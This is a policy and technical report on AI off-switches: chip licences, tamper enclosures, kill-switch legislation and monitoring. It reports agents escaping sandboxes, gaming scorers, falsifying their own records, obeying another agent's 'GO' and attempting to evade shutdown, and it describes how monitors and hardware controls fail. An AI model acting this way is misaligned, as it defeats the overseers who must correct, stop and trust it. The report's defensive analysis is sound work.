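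5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

An old licence is useless because the block now requires a different nonce. This also prevents the stockpiling that was a problem in the firmware design. The nonce is 128 bits long, and Petrie estimates the chance that a new one matches any already licensed at about 1 in 10²⁵. That figure is for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, with every block using two licences a day for five years.

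The main design also avoids the problem of protecting a stored secret, which occupied the makers of bank modules for decades. A bank's module needs a mesh, a battery and a fast way to erase memory to protect its secret. Petrie's block contains only a public key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it and would have to alter the circuit.

The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks, that makes

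40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would make up 0.5% of them. This estimate leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences around the chip, and Petrie warns that adding thousands of blocks could complicate the layout.

### What the extra blocks cost an attacker

Defeating one block frees only a tiny part of the chip. Petrie expects that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits that the design places right beside them. The smallest features on the latest AI chips are also finer than most focused ion beam machines can resolve.

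Suppose one alteration nevertheless took ten minutes on a machine that rents for $100 an hour, the price Anderson gave for 2020. Altering one block would cost about $17. Altering all 10,000 would take ten weeks of continuous work and cost about $167,000, for a chip worth about $30,000. If each alteration also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the chip, only 37% of chips would survive all 10,000.

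Nearly all of that is marginal cost, which the attacker pays again for every chip. This suits Petrie's aim of preventing the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has $1 billion to spend. At $167,000 per chip, the project would run out of money after about 6,000 chips, even if it ruined none. But it could afford to spend $100,000 per chip on 10,000 chips, so making the attack cost more than a new chip would not be enough to stop it.

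The calculation assumes that the attacker has to deal with the blocks one at a time. A mistake in the design would appear in all 10,000 of them. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip:

| Kind of block | What it relies on | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random nonces and a public-key signature method called ECDSA | Fails if somebody breaks ECDSA |
| Counter | A permanent count of licences used, instead of random nonces | Needs about 2,000 bits of write-once memory for five years of daily licences |
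| Shared key | A secret key that the authorizer also holds | An attacker might extract the key from the chip |
| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also holds | Each licence reveals some of the bits, so licences have to last about a month |

In the last kind, the nonce selects 50 of the secret bits, and a valid licence must contain them. A hundred licences over five years would reveal at most half the bits. Someone who had recorded all of those licences would still need about 34 million guesses to forge a new one, which would take about a year at one guess a second. This is very weak by cryptographic standards, but no mathematical discovery could reduce the number of guesses needed.

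If every kind of block controls something essential, an attacker who breaks one kind still has a locked chip. But each added block is another part that could stop the chip by mistake, a drawback nuclear weapons designers also face when they add a second lock. Suppose each block has a one in a million chance of wrongly rejecting a valid licence. With 10,000 blocks, about 1% of renewals would fail somewhere on the chip. At two renewals a day, the average chip would stop by mistake every 50 days, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would have 2,000 such failures a day. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects the methods that keep other parts of a chip reliable to limit this risk.

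Nobody has built a chip with these blocks, so nobody has tested how well they resist attack or how often they fail. The design would also take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding security hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

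### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the lock beside the AI chip. A *guarantee processor* sits between the chip and the outside world and can monitor the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-responsive enclosure surrounds both. The researchers call the combination a flexHEG.

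Besides acting as a lock, the guarantee processor could certify that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to run large training jobs without a licence. The chip's owner or a group of governments would set the rules, depending on the arrangement.

The processor might have to install a signed update every three months to keep the rules current, and block the chip if it doesn't. This is a slow dead man's switch, and the owner can undo the block by installing the update.

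The enclosure's response is harder to undo. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secrets, including the key it uses to sign its claims. Petrie and colleagues mention permanently disabling the AI chip only as an option. They also keep the tamper circuit apart from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely. This prevents a hacker who takes over the processors from destroying a whole data centre, but it also prevents a government from doing so.

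A chip may still be able to compute after its keys are erased. Petrie and Aarne write that erasing secrets is enough to protect data, but that enforcing limits on future use requires disabling the chip before an attacker gets round the controls. They list three ways to disable it. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip, and an engineer could add them to an existing product. Thousands of tiny one-time switches could permanently change the circuits, but the manufacturer would have to design them into the chip. A reactive material called nanothermite could burn the chip's surface, which they describe as more experimental.

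An enclosure that works as a physically unclonable function (PUF) would need no battery, but it would protect an AI chip less well than it protects a bank's keys. Damaging the enclosure would destroy the key to something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But every chip of that type runs the same firmware, so one dishonest employee could leak a copy that an attacker could use to unlock them all.

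### Heat and repairs

The enclosure also has to let out the chip's heat, which for Nvidia's B200 is up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. A protective layer between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Alternatively, the cooler could go inside the enclosure too, with air or liquid passing through the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam with no straight path through it, which a radio sensor could monitor for damage. For liquid, a sealed loop could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

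A larger enclosure would be easier to design because it wouldn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. It might hold a whole rack, such as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 chips. But together those chips could produce 86 kilowatts of heat, and an attacker would need to open only one enclosure to reach them all.

Repairs would also become harder, because the enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that an enclosure contains a failed chip by the end of the year is 34% with eight chips and about 98% with 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips. They expect this to work better in an NVL72, where the chips connect through a central hub, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

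Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. They also wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. The only prototype they describe measures an accelerator's power use, which can help show what the chip is doing but can't stop the chip.

The enclosures are supposed to withstand even highly motivated governments. Petrie and Aarne think that governments can probably defeat the best ones available today, and that the marginal cost of doing so is hard to estimate. Such enclosures may still be adequate for checking that states are keeping an agreement, because inspectors would only need to notice tampering with a large number of devices. But if a government had openly abandoned the agreement, only the enclosure would prevent it from tampering.

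### A switch that waits for a command

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a trusted monitor outside the chip that sends a 64-byte coded message to make the chip slow down or stop. A small circuit scans the data that the chip writes to memory, detects the message and checks it with a secret key. A counter prevents anyone from reusing an old message. The circuit is invisible to the operating system and the AI model, and no software can switch it off.

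Forzani added the circuit to detailed digital descriptions of two graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. This is more evidence than exists for Petrie's blocks, though it comes from design files, not a manufactured chip. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds assuming a billion cycles a second. The cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area.

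That is about the size of one or two of Petrie's blocks. The small size and low cost both come from using a single circuit, which also means an attacker with physical access has only one thing to disable. The circuit also holds a secret key, which Petrie's main design avoids.

Forzani also tried to hide the stop message in ordinary-looking sentences, which a language model would have to process before the circuit could read the message. This only partly worked, because statistical analysis could pick out the sentences and the decoding program behaved differently from normal use of the model.

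Hiding the message matters because this switch depends on the message getting through. Petrie chose licences instead because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

### How long a licence should last

That choice delays shutdown. If the authorizer renews a 12-hour licence and decides a minute later that the chip should stop, the chip can run for almost another 12 hours. If the decision comes at a random moment and the authorizer renews each licence just as it runs out, the average delay is six hours.

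A shorter licence reduces the delay but makes network faults more costly. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every chip asks for a new licence when half its allowance is left, so that it has some time in reserve:

| Full allowance | Longest run after a decision to stop | Network fault that every chip can survive | Signatures needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | About 560,000 |
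| 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | About 46,000 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3½ days | About 3,300 |

Suppose the network fails for eight hours and an idle chip costs its owner $2 an hour. With one-hour licences, every chip stops and the owner loses about $1.45 million. With 12-hour licences, a third of the chips stop for an average of one hour, and the owner loses about $67,000. With seven-day licences, no chips stop. The loss with 12-hour licences could be higher if all the chips were working on one job, because the job might halt as soon as the first few chips did.

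Petrie's figures show the same conflict. The calculation about repeated nonces assumes two licences a day, but Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that engineers have time to fix network faults. Petrie also suggests backup routes such as satellite links, or carrying the licences to the data centre on a storage device. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions the size of a licence and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

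Each block's allowance resets to zero when the power goes off, so a power cut would lock every chip until new licences arrived, even if the old ones had not run out. If a storm brought down both the power and the network, the data centre could not restart when the electricity came back.

A "12-hour" licence may also last longer than 12 hours. The blocks count operations and have no clock, so a chip running at a quarter of its normal speed would take two days to use up its allowance. A true time limit needs a clock that the owner can't slow down, and Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their requirements for a flexHEG.

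These delays make licences more suitable for some dangers than for others. Someone who steals a truckload of chips could use them for a few days at most, and a regulator could stop a months-long training run before it finished. But a switch that takes 12 hours could not replace OpenAI's emergency procedure, which has a 30-minute limit.

### Who holds the signing key

Thousands of blocks make a chip expensive to attack physically, but they do not protect against a stolen signing key. Anyone with the authorizer's private key can sign valid licences for every block on every chip that trusts that key. Unlocking each additional chip then costs almost nothing.

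Petrie recommends keeping the key in certified hardware security modules, so the security of a new AI chip would depend on the same kind of device that protects a bank's PINs. In the example above, the module would also have to sign tens of thousands of licences a second, so it would constantly accept requests through the interface where such modules have proved weakest.

Losing the key would be as serious as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no chip could ever get another licence. The authorizer therefore needs backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that somebody might steal.

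Splitting the authority between several organizations helps with both problems. Suppose there are three authorizers, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a 1% chance of being unable to sign:

| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt authorizers can issue licences | Chance that nobody can get a licence |
|---|---|---|
| One authorizer only | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

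Requiring two of three improves on a single authorizer in both respects, provided the three are independent. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all.

Guarding the key is not enough if someone can forge signatures without it. Petrie warns that an attacker might do this by exploiting a weakness in the signature method, possibly with a quantum computer.

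If somebody found such a weakness in ECDSA, the signature method in Petrie's main design, a manufacturer could update a firmware lock to use another method, provided the chip had room for it. Petrie's blocks have the method and the public key built into the silicon, so an attacker cannot change them, but nobody can repair them either. The owner would have to replace the chips or accept that the lock no longer worked.

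Mixing different kinds of block would limit the damage. Petrie recommends that some use quantum-resistant signatures and that some, ideally, use no cryptography.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, opposes building off-switches into them. It made its case in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* attributes to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. At the time, some US lawmakers wanted controls in AI chips, while Chinese officials alleged that the chips already contained them.

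Reber argues that a built-in kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit, and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in data centres, so anyone who gained control of the switch could do enormous damage. Good security uses several layers so that no single failure can bring down a system, and a kill switch would create a single point of failure. Customers would also stop trusting American technology.

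The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made people less confident in the systems that used it.

The argument about a single point of failure is strong, and it also applies to Petrie's design. Ten thousand blocks remove the single point of failure on the chip, but the signing key is another. Petrie accepts that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie and colleagues also concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could be abused, and propose requiring several major states to approve any rule.

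Other parts of the argument are weaker. Reber objects to secret backdoors and to switches that work without the user's knowledge, but Petrie and colleagues want an open design that anyone can inspect. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to people's messages, whereas a licence gives the authorizer no access to a customer's data. The nonces do have to leave the building, which Petrie admits may worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet. A rule could also exempt medical scanners and cars. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

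Reber's alternative is optional software that customers control, such as tools for monitoring and updating their chips. This works when the customer wants the protection, but not against a smuggler or an owner who has decided to break an agreement, because either could turn the software off.

Supporters of chip controls have mostly answered the industry on a different point, whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that proposed rules for tracking chips were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the rules, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the opposite. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, by his account, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can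 do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. His account also concerns finding chips, not switching them off, so it does not answer Reber's security argument.

### Chip-security bills in Congress

Foster sponsors the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. According to Slashdot, the bill would require tracking technology in advanced chips and left open the possibility of further measures, including remote kill switches. Newsroom America describes three ways to comply with the current draft: data centre inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips.

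The signals work because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message from a computer at a known location within a thousandth of a second, it can't be more than 150 km from that computer. Real networks are slower than light, so a late answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away.

Nvidia has begun to do some of this itself. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would expand its export-control programme by requiring "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

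Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, and that the research group CSET says such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is precise enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

In early December Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the package.

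The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others as powerful for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. As Faisal describes them, none of the three would require a manufacturer to build in an off-switch, so a regulator who used the tracking rules to find a smuggled chip in China would have no way to turn it off.

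## When the opponent is the system being stopped

Banks and armies designed their tamper protection to stop people. An off-switch for an AI system may have to work against software that is already running on the protected hardware, which changes four of the assumptions behind a bank's hardware security module (HSM).

| | Bank's HSM | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the attacker | Outside the enclosure, with tools | Inside, acting through software, accounts and people |
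| Cost of a stop | The module may destroy what it guards | The operator may need the system back |
| Copies | The owner can keep a key in one module and a few known backups | The model's weights may be in many places |
| Misuse of the alarm | One bank loses a module | Everyone who relies on the system loses it at once |

These differences matter only if AI systems really do act against their operators' controls. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI.

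### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with other agents or the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached each other and the internet, then broke into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

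METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

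Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some also tried to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

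The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to avoid being switched off, and some that found the message board refused to take part. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents will work around technical controls that block a goal, but weaker evidence that they would attack an off-switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid shutdown (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

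Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta saw escapes similar to OpenAI's in internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

OpenAI's timeline suggests that the weakest part of its off-switch was the trigger. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May. Later that month an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand why this mattered. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, and the agents had built another by 8 July.

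The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and was winding down by the 13th. After a security alert, OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the 19th, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour. As far as the company's account shows, the runs stopped once someone decided to stop them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI said it had closely monitored only the workloads it considered riskiest.

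### An attacker that is already inside

In July, the agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and eventually gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers. A mesh around those computers would have detected nothing, because nobody opened a case or drilled through a cover. Physical protection for AI chips is still useful against a thief or a government evading a licence, but it doesn't address this kind of attacker.

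The closer precedent is the HSMs whose keys were extracted through their ordinary commands. Two remedies carry over well. One is to give the untrusted side as few commands and shared services as possible. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. The other is to keep the stop mechanism out of reach of the software it may have to stop, as IBM did when it built the 4758's tamper response in hardware. An administrator can usually start, stop and reconfigure anything on a cluster, so its off-switch should have its own accounts on separate machines.

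Signed orders are useful for controlling AI agents too. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization. A bank's module would have rejected an order without a valid signature. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which may help, but the model still decides which instructions to trust.

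There is less evidence about AI systems working through people. The actions the AI Security Institute recorded included attempts to create fake online identities. In July an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another agent objected. Neither case resembles the dishonest engineer who talked bank managers into typing their key parts into a laptop, but an off-switch designer would be unwise to rule out an AI system deceiving people in that way.

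Scale is harder to deal with. The grading schemes for HSMs assume that experts and their time are scarce, but OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. With 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%, and if they can communicate, that agent can share it with the rest. A Common Criteria score based on months of expert work would be a poor guide to how long a protection would last against that many agents.

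### OpenAI's new procedure

OpenAI described its new monitoring in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, and the procedure was still in place when Axios described it in September. It works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step.
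2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern.
4. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The two limits together allow about an hour. The agents could do a lot in that time, since they posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour during the July incident. But an hour would probably have been short enough to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

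That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The estimate doesn't show how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar behaviour. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the model activity it covers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that monitors on its Astra models can automatically stop customers' suspicious tasks without waiting for staff. In ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. If another company's software is using the model, the task just stops. OpenAI admits the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

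### What an independent trigger would need

In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of the research group CSET compare these switches to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in dangerous conditions. Engineers normally give such a system its own sensors and controls, so that the fault it is meant to catch can't also disable it.

An AI off-switch would need the same separation, starting with the evidence that triggers it. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Much of what the public knows about the July incident comes from this reasoning, but the model produces it, and the agents involved were trying to falsify their records. A more independent trigger would also use evidence that the system doesn't produce, such as network traffic recorded by separate equipment, and would store it where the system can't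 access it.

The monitor's judgement has to be independent as well. In the Anthropic test described earlier, monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten runs, and caught 8 in all ten. Those figures mean that a single run missed at most 77% of the attacks on average. If the misses had been independent, all ten runs together would have missed about

0.77¹⁰ × 40 ≈ 3 attacks.

The repeated runs actually missed 20, so they added much less protection than their number suggests. Two monitors built from the same model could have the same problem. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

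The people who respond to the alert need a view of the system that doesn't pass through software the system can change, and enough authority to stop work that their colleagues want to continue. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The history of shared control in banks suggests that stopping and restarting should have different rules. If one person can stop a run but several must agree to restart it, a single dishonest or absent employee can't keep a dangerous system running.

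An off-switch probably can't be completely independent of the system it is meant to stop. A mesh around a computer can work independently of it because the mesh detects only whether something has crossed a boundary. A monitor that judges whether an agent is misbehaving has to understand what the agent is doing, and at present that often takes another AI model. An expiring licence removes the need to detect an emergency, but somebody still has to use the same kind of evidence to decide whether to renew it.

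### Stopping a system without losing it

A bank's module can erase its keys at the first serious alarm because the bank has backups. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model responsible instead of deleting them. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, so an off-switch that erased everything would have left them little to investigate.

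A stop that can be undone is also easier to justify on weak evidence. Suppose a real incident would cost $100 million and a needless pause would cost $1 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If the response instead destroyed a model worth $1 billion, that chance would have to exceed 91%. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models, and it restarted its largest run on 28 August. The company says the delays were costly, but it still had the models.

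The weights that remain after a stop need protection, and the HSM record applies here almost unchanged. A model that isn't running can't do anything, so the likely attacker is again a person with tools or a stolen password. The operator could encrypt the quarantined weights and keep the key in an HSM under shared control, but that would protect only the copies the operator knows about.

### Copies and electricity

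A company that serves a model to the public loads the same weights onto many machines. The July incident led OpenAI to tighten access to its weights, but the company expects openly available models to reach similar capabilities soon. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't revoke their copies.

To stop an unauthorized copy, the authorities would have to take away its computing power. Chip licences could do this, but only on chips built or updated to require them. The other obvious method is to cut the electricity.

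Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system. They considered the case in which cutting the power would be most useful, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, officials might have trouble physically locating the system. If the company running it refused to cooperate, they would realistically have to go through the courts.

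A data centre's backup power would also make it harder to shut down. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The owners had installed it to prevent accidental shutdowns, but such equipment can also defeat a deliberate one.

### Misuse of the switch

A saboteur could stop an AI system just by setting off its alarm, as with a bank's module, but far more people may depend on the AI system. An attacker, a careless employee or a government could stop it for the wrong reasons.

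On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for using it.

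False alarms do less damage if the switch stops as little as possible. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. If a monitor checks a million tasks a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, stopping only the flagged tasks interrupts 100 users. Stopping the whole model at each alarm would take the service down 100 times a day, and its operator would soon turn the monitor off.

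Narrow stops are weak against agents that cooperate. In July, stopping one agent would have left hundreds of others working, with access to whatever it had posted. A designer therefore needs both narrow and broad stops, with stronger safeguards on the broad one because it affects everybody. HSMs are only a partial model for this. Some can lock themselves or erase their keys depending on the alarm, but their response doesn't have to account for the loss to millions of users.

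### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

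The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

Companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

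DHS could order the company to slow or stop the system after an incident, once it had consulted the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying the order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A system that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine could exceed its daily revenue.

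The bill requires a company to have an off-switch but sets no standard for how well the switch must resist tampering. DHS would have to publish shutdown standards, but they would be voluntary. DHS would check that a company had carried out an emergency order, but the bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch beforehand. A violation caused by a technical defect wouldn't count if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore avoid a fine by repairing it afterwards.

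A company that received an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and its records of the system's activity, which is the opposite of zeroization. Keeping them makes sense for investigators and for a company that successfully appeals, but the bill sets no standard for protecting the preserved weights either.

The bill probably wouldn't have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A lawyer might argue that this exclusion no longer applied once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill still wouldn't have covered the main model, since OpenAI didn't offer it to anyone else.

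At the end of November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He also wants federal AI rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. As introduced, a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

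### The debate over the Act

Supporters of the bill point out that no law requires companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that backs the bill, argues that governments need their own shutdown power. If one developer noticed a serious problem in another company's system, it could take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

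The bill would help with persuasion, because a company would have to obey a DHS order. It might do less about speed, because DHS must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials, and companies have 15 days to report what they know.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, October 2026) objected that lawmakers had left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Act answers the first question by giving the decision to DHS, which Lieu's office presents as an improvement on the June order to Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had to rely on export law. But a company's first appeal goes back to DHS, the order stays in force in the meantime, and the appeal fails if DHS doesn't reply within five days. The company can then go to a federal appeals court.

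The other two questions are harder to answer from the text. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it is unclear whether an order would cover older versions of a model or copies that customers run themselves. The definition of losing control is also very broad. OpenAI says that current models, including its own, sometimes earn rewards in ways their developers didn't intend. Read literally, the bill could count a coding agent's cheating on a customer's task as an incident, although DHS's response would have to be proportionate.

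CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* raises much the same objections that Nvidia raised to switches in chips, namely that such switches are backdoors and would put off foreign customers. It also argues that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of danger, and favors mandatory testing, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability.

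The backdoor argument is weaker here than it was for chips. The bill lets DHS issue an order but gives it no direct means of shutting a model down, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. The worry about foreign customers is more persuasive after the June order, but that order also showed that Washington can cut them off without this bill. By contrast, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares the switch to a car's brakes and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

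The critics' point about attackers is stronger if companies respond to the law by building one central control that can stop everything. That control would be worth attacking, and the bill doesn't specify how to protect it. Colgan and colleagues complain more broadly that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. When DHS writes its rules, it could require laboratories to test AI off-switches, as they already test HSMs.
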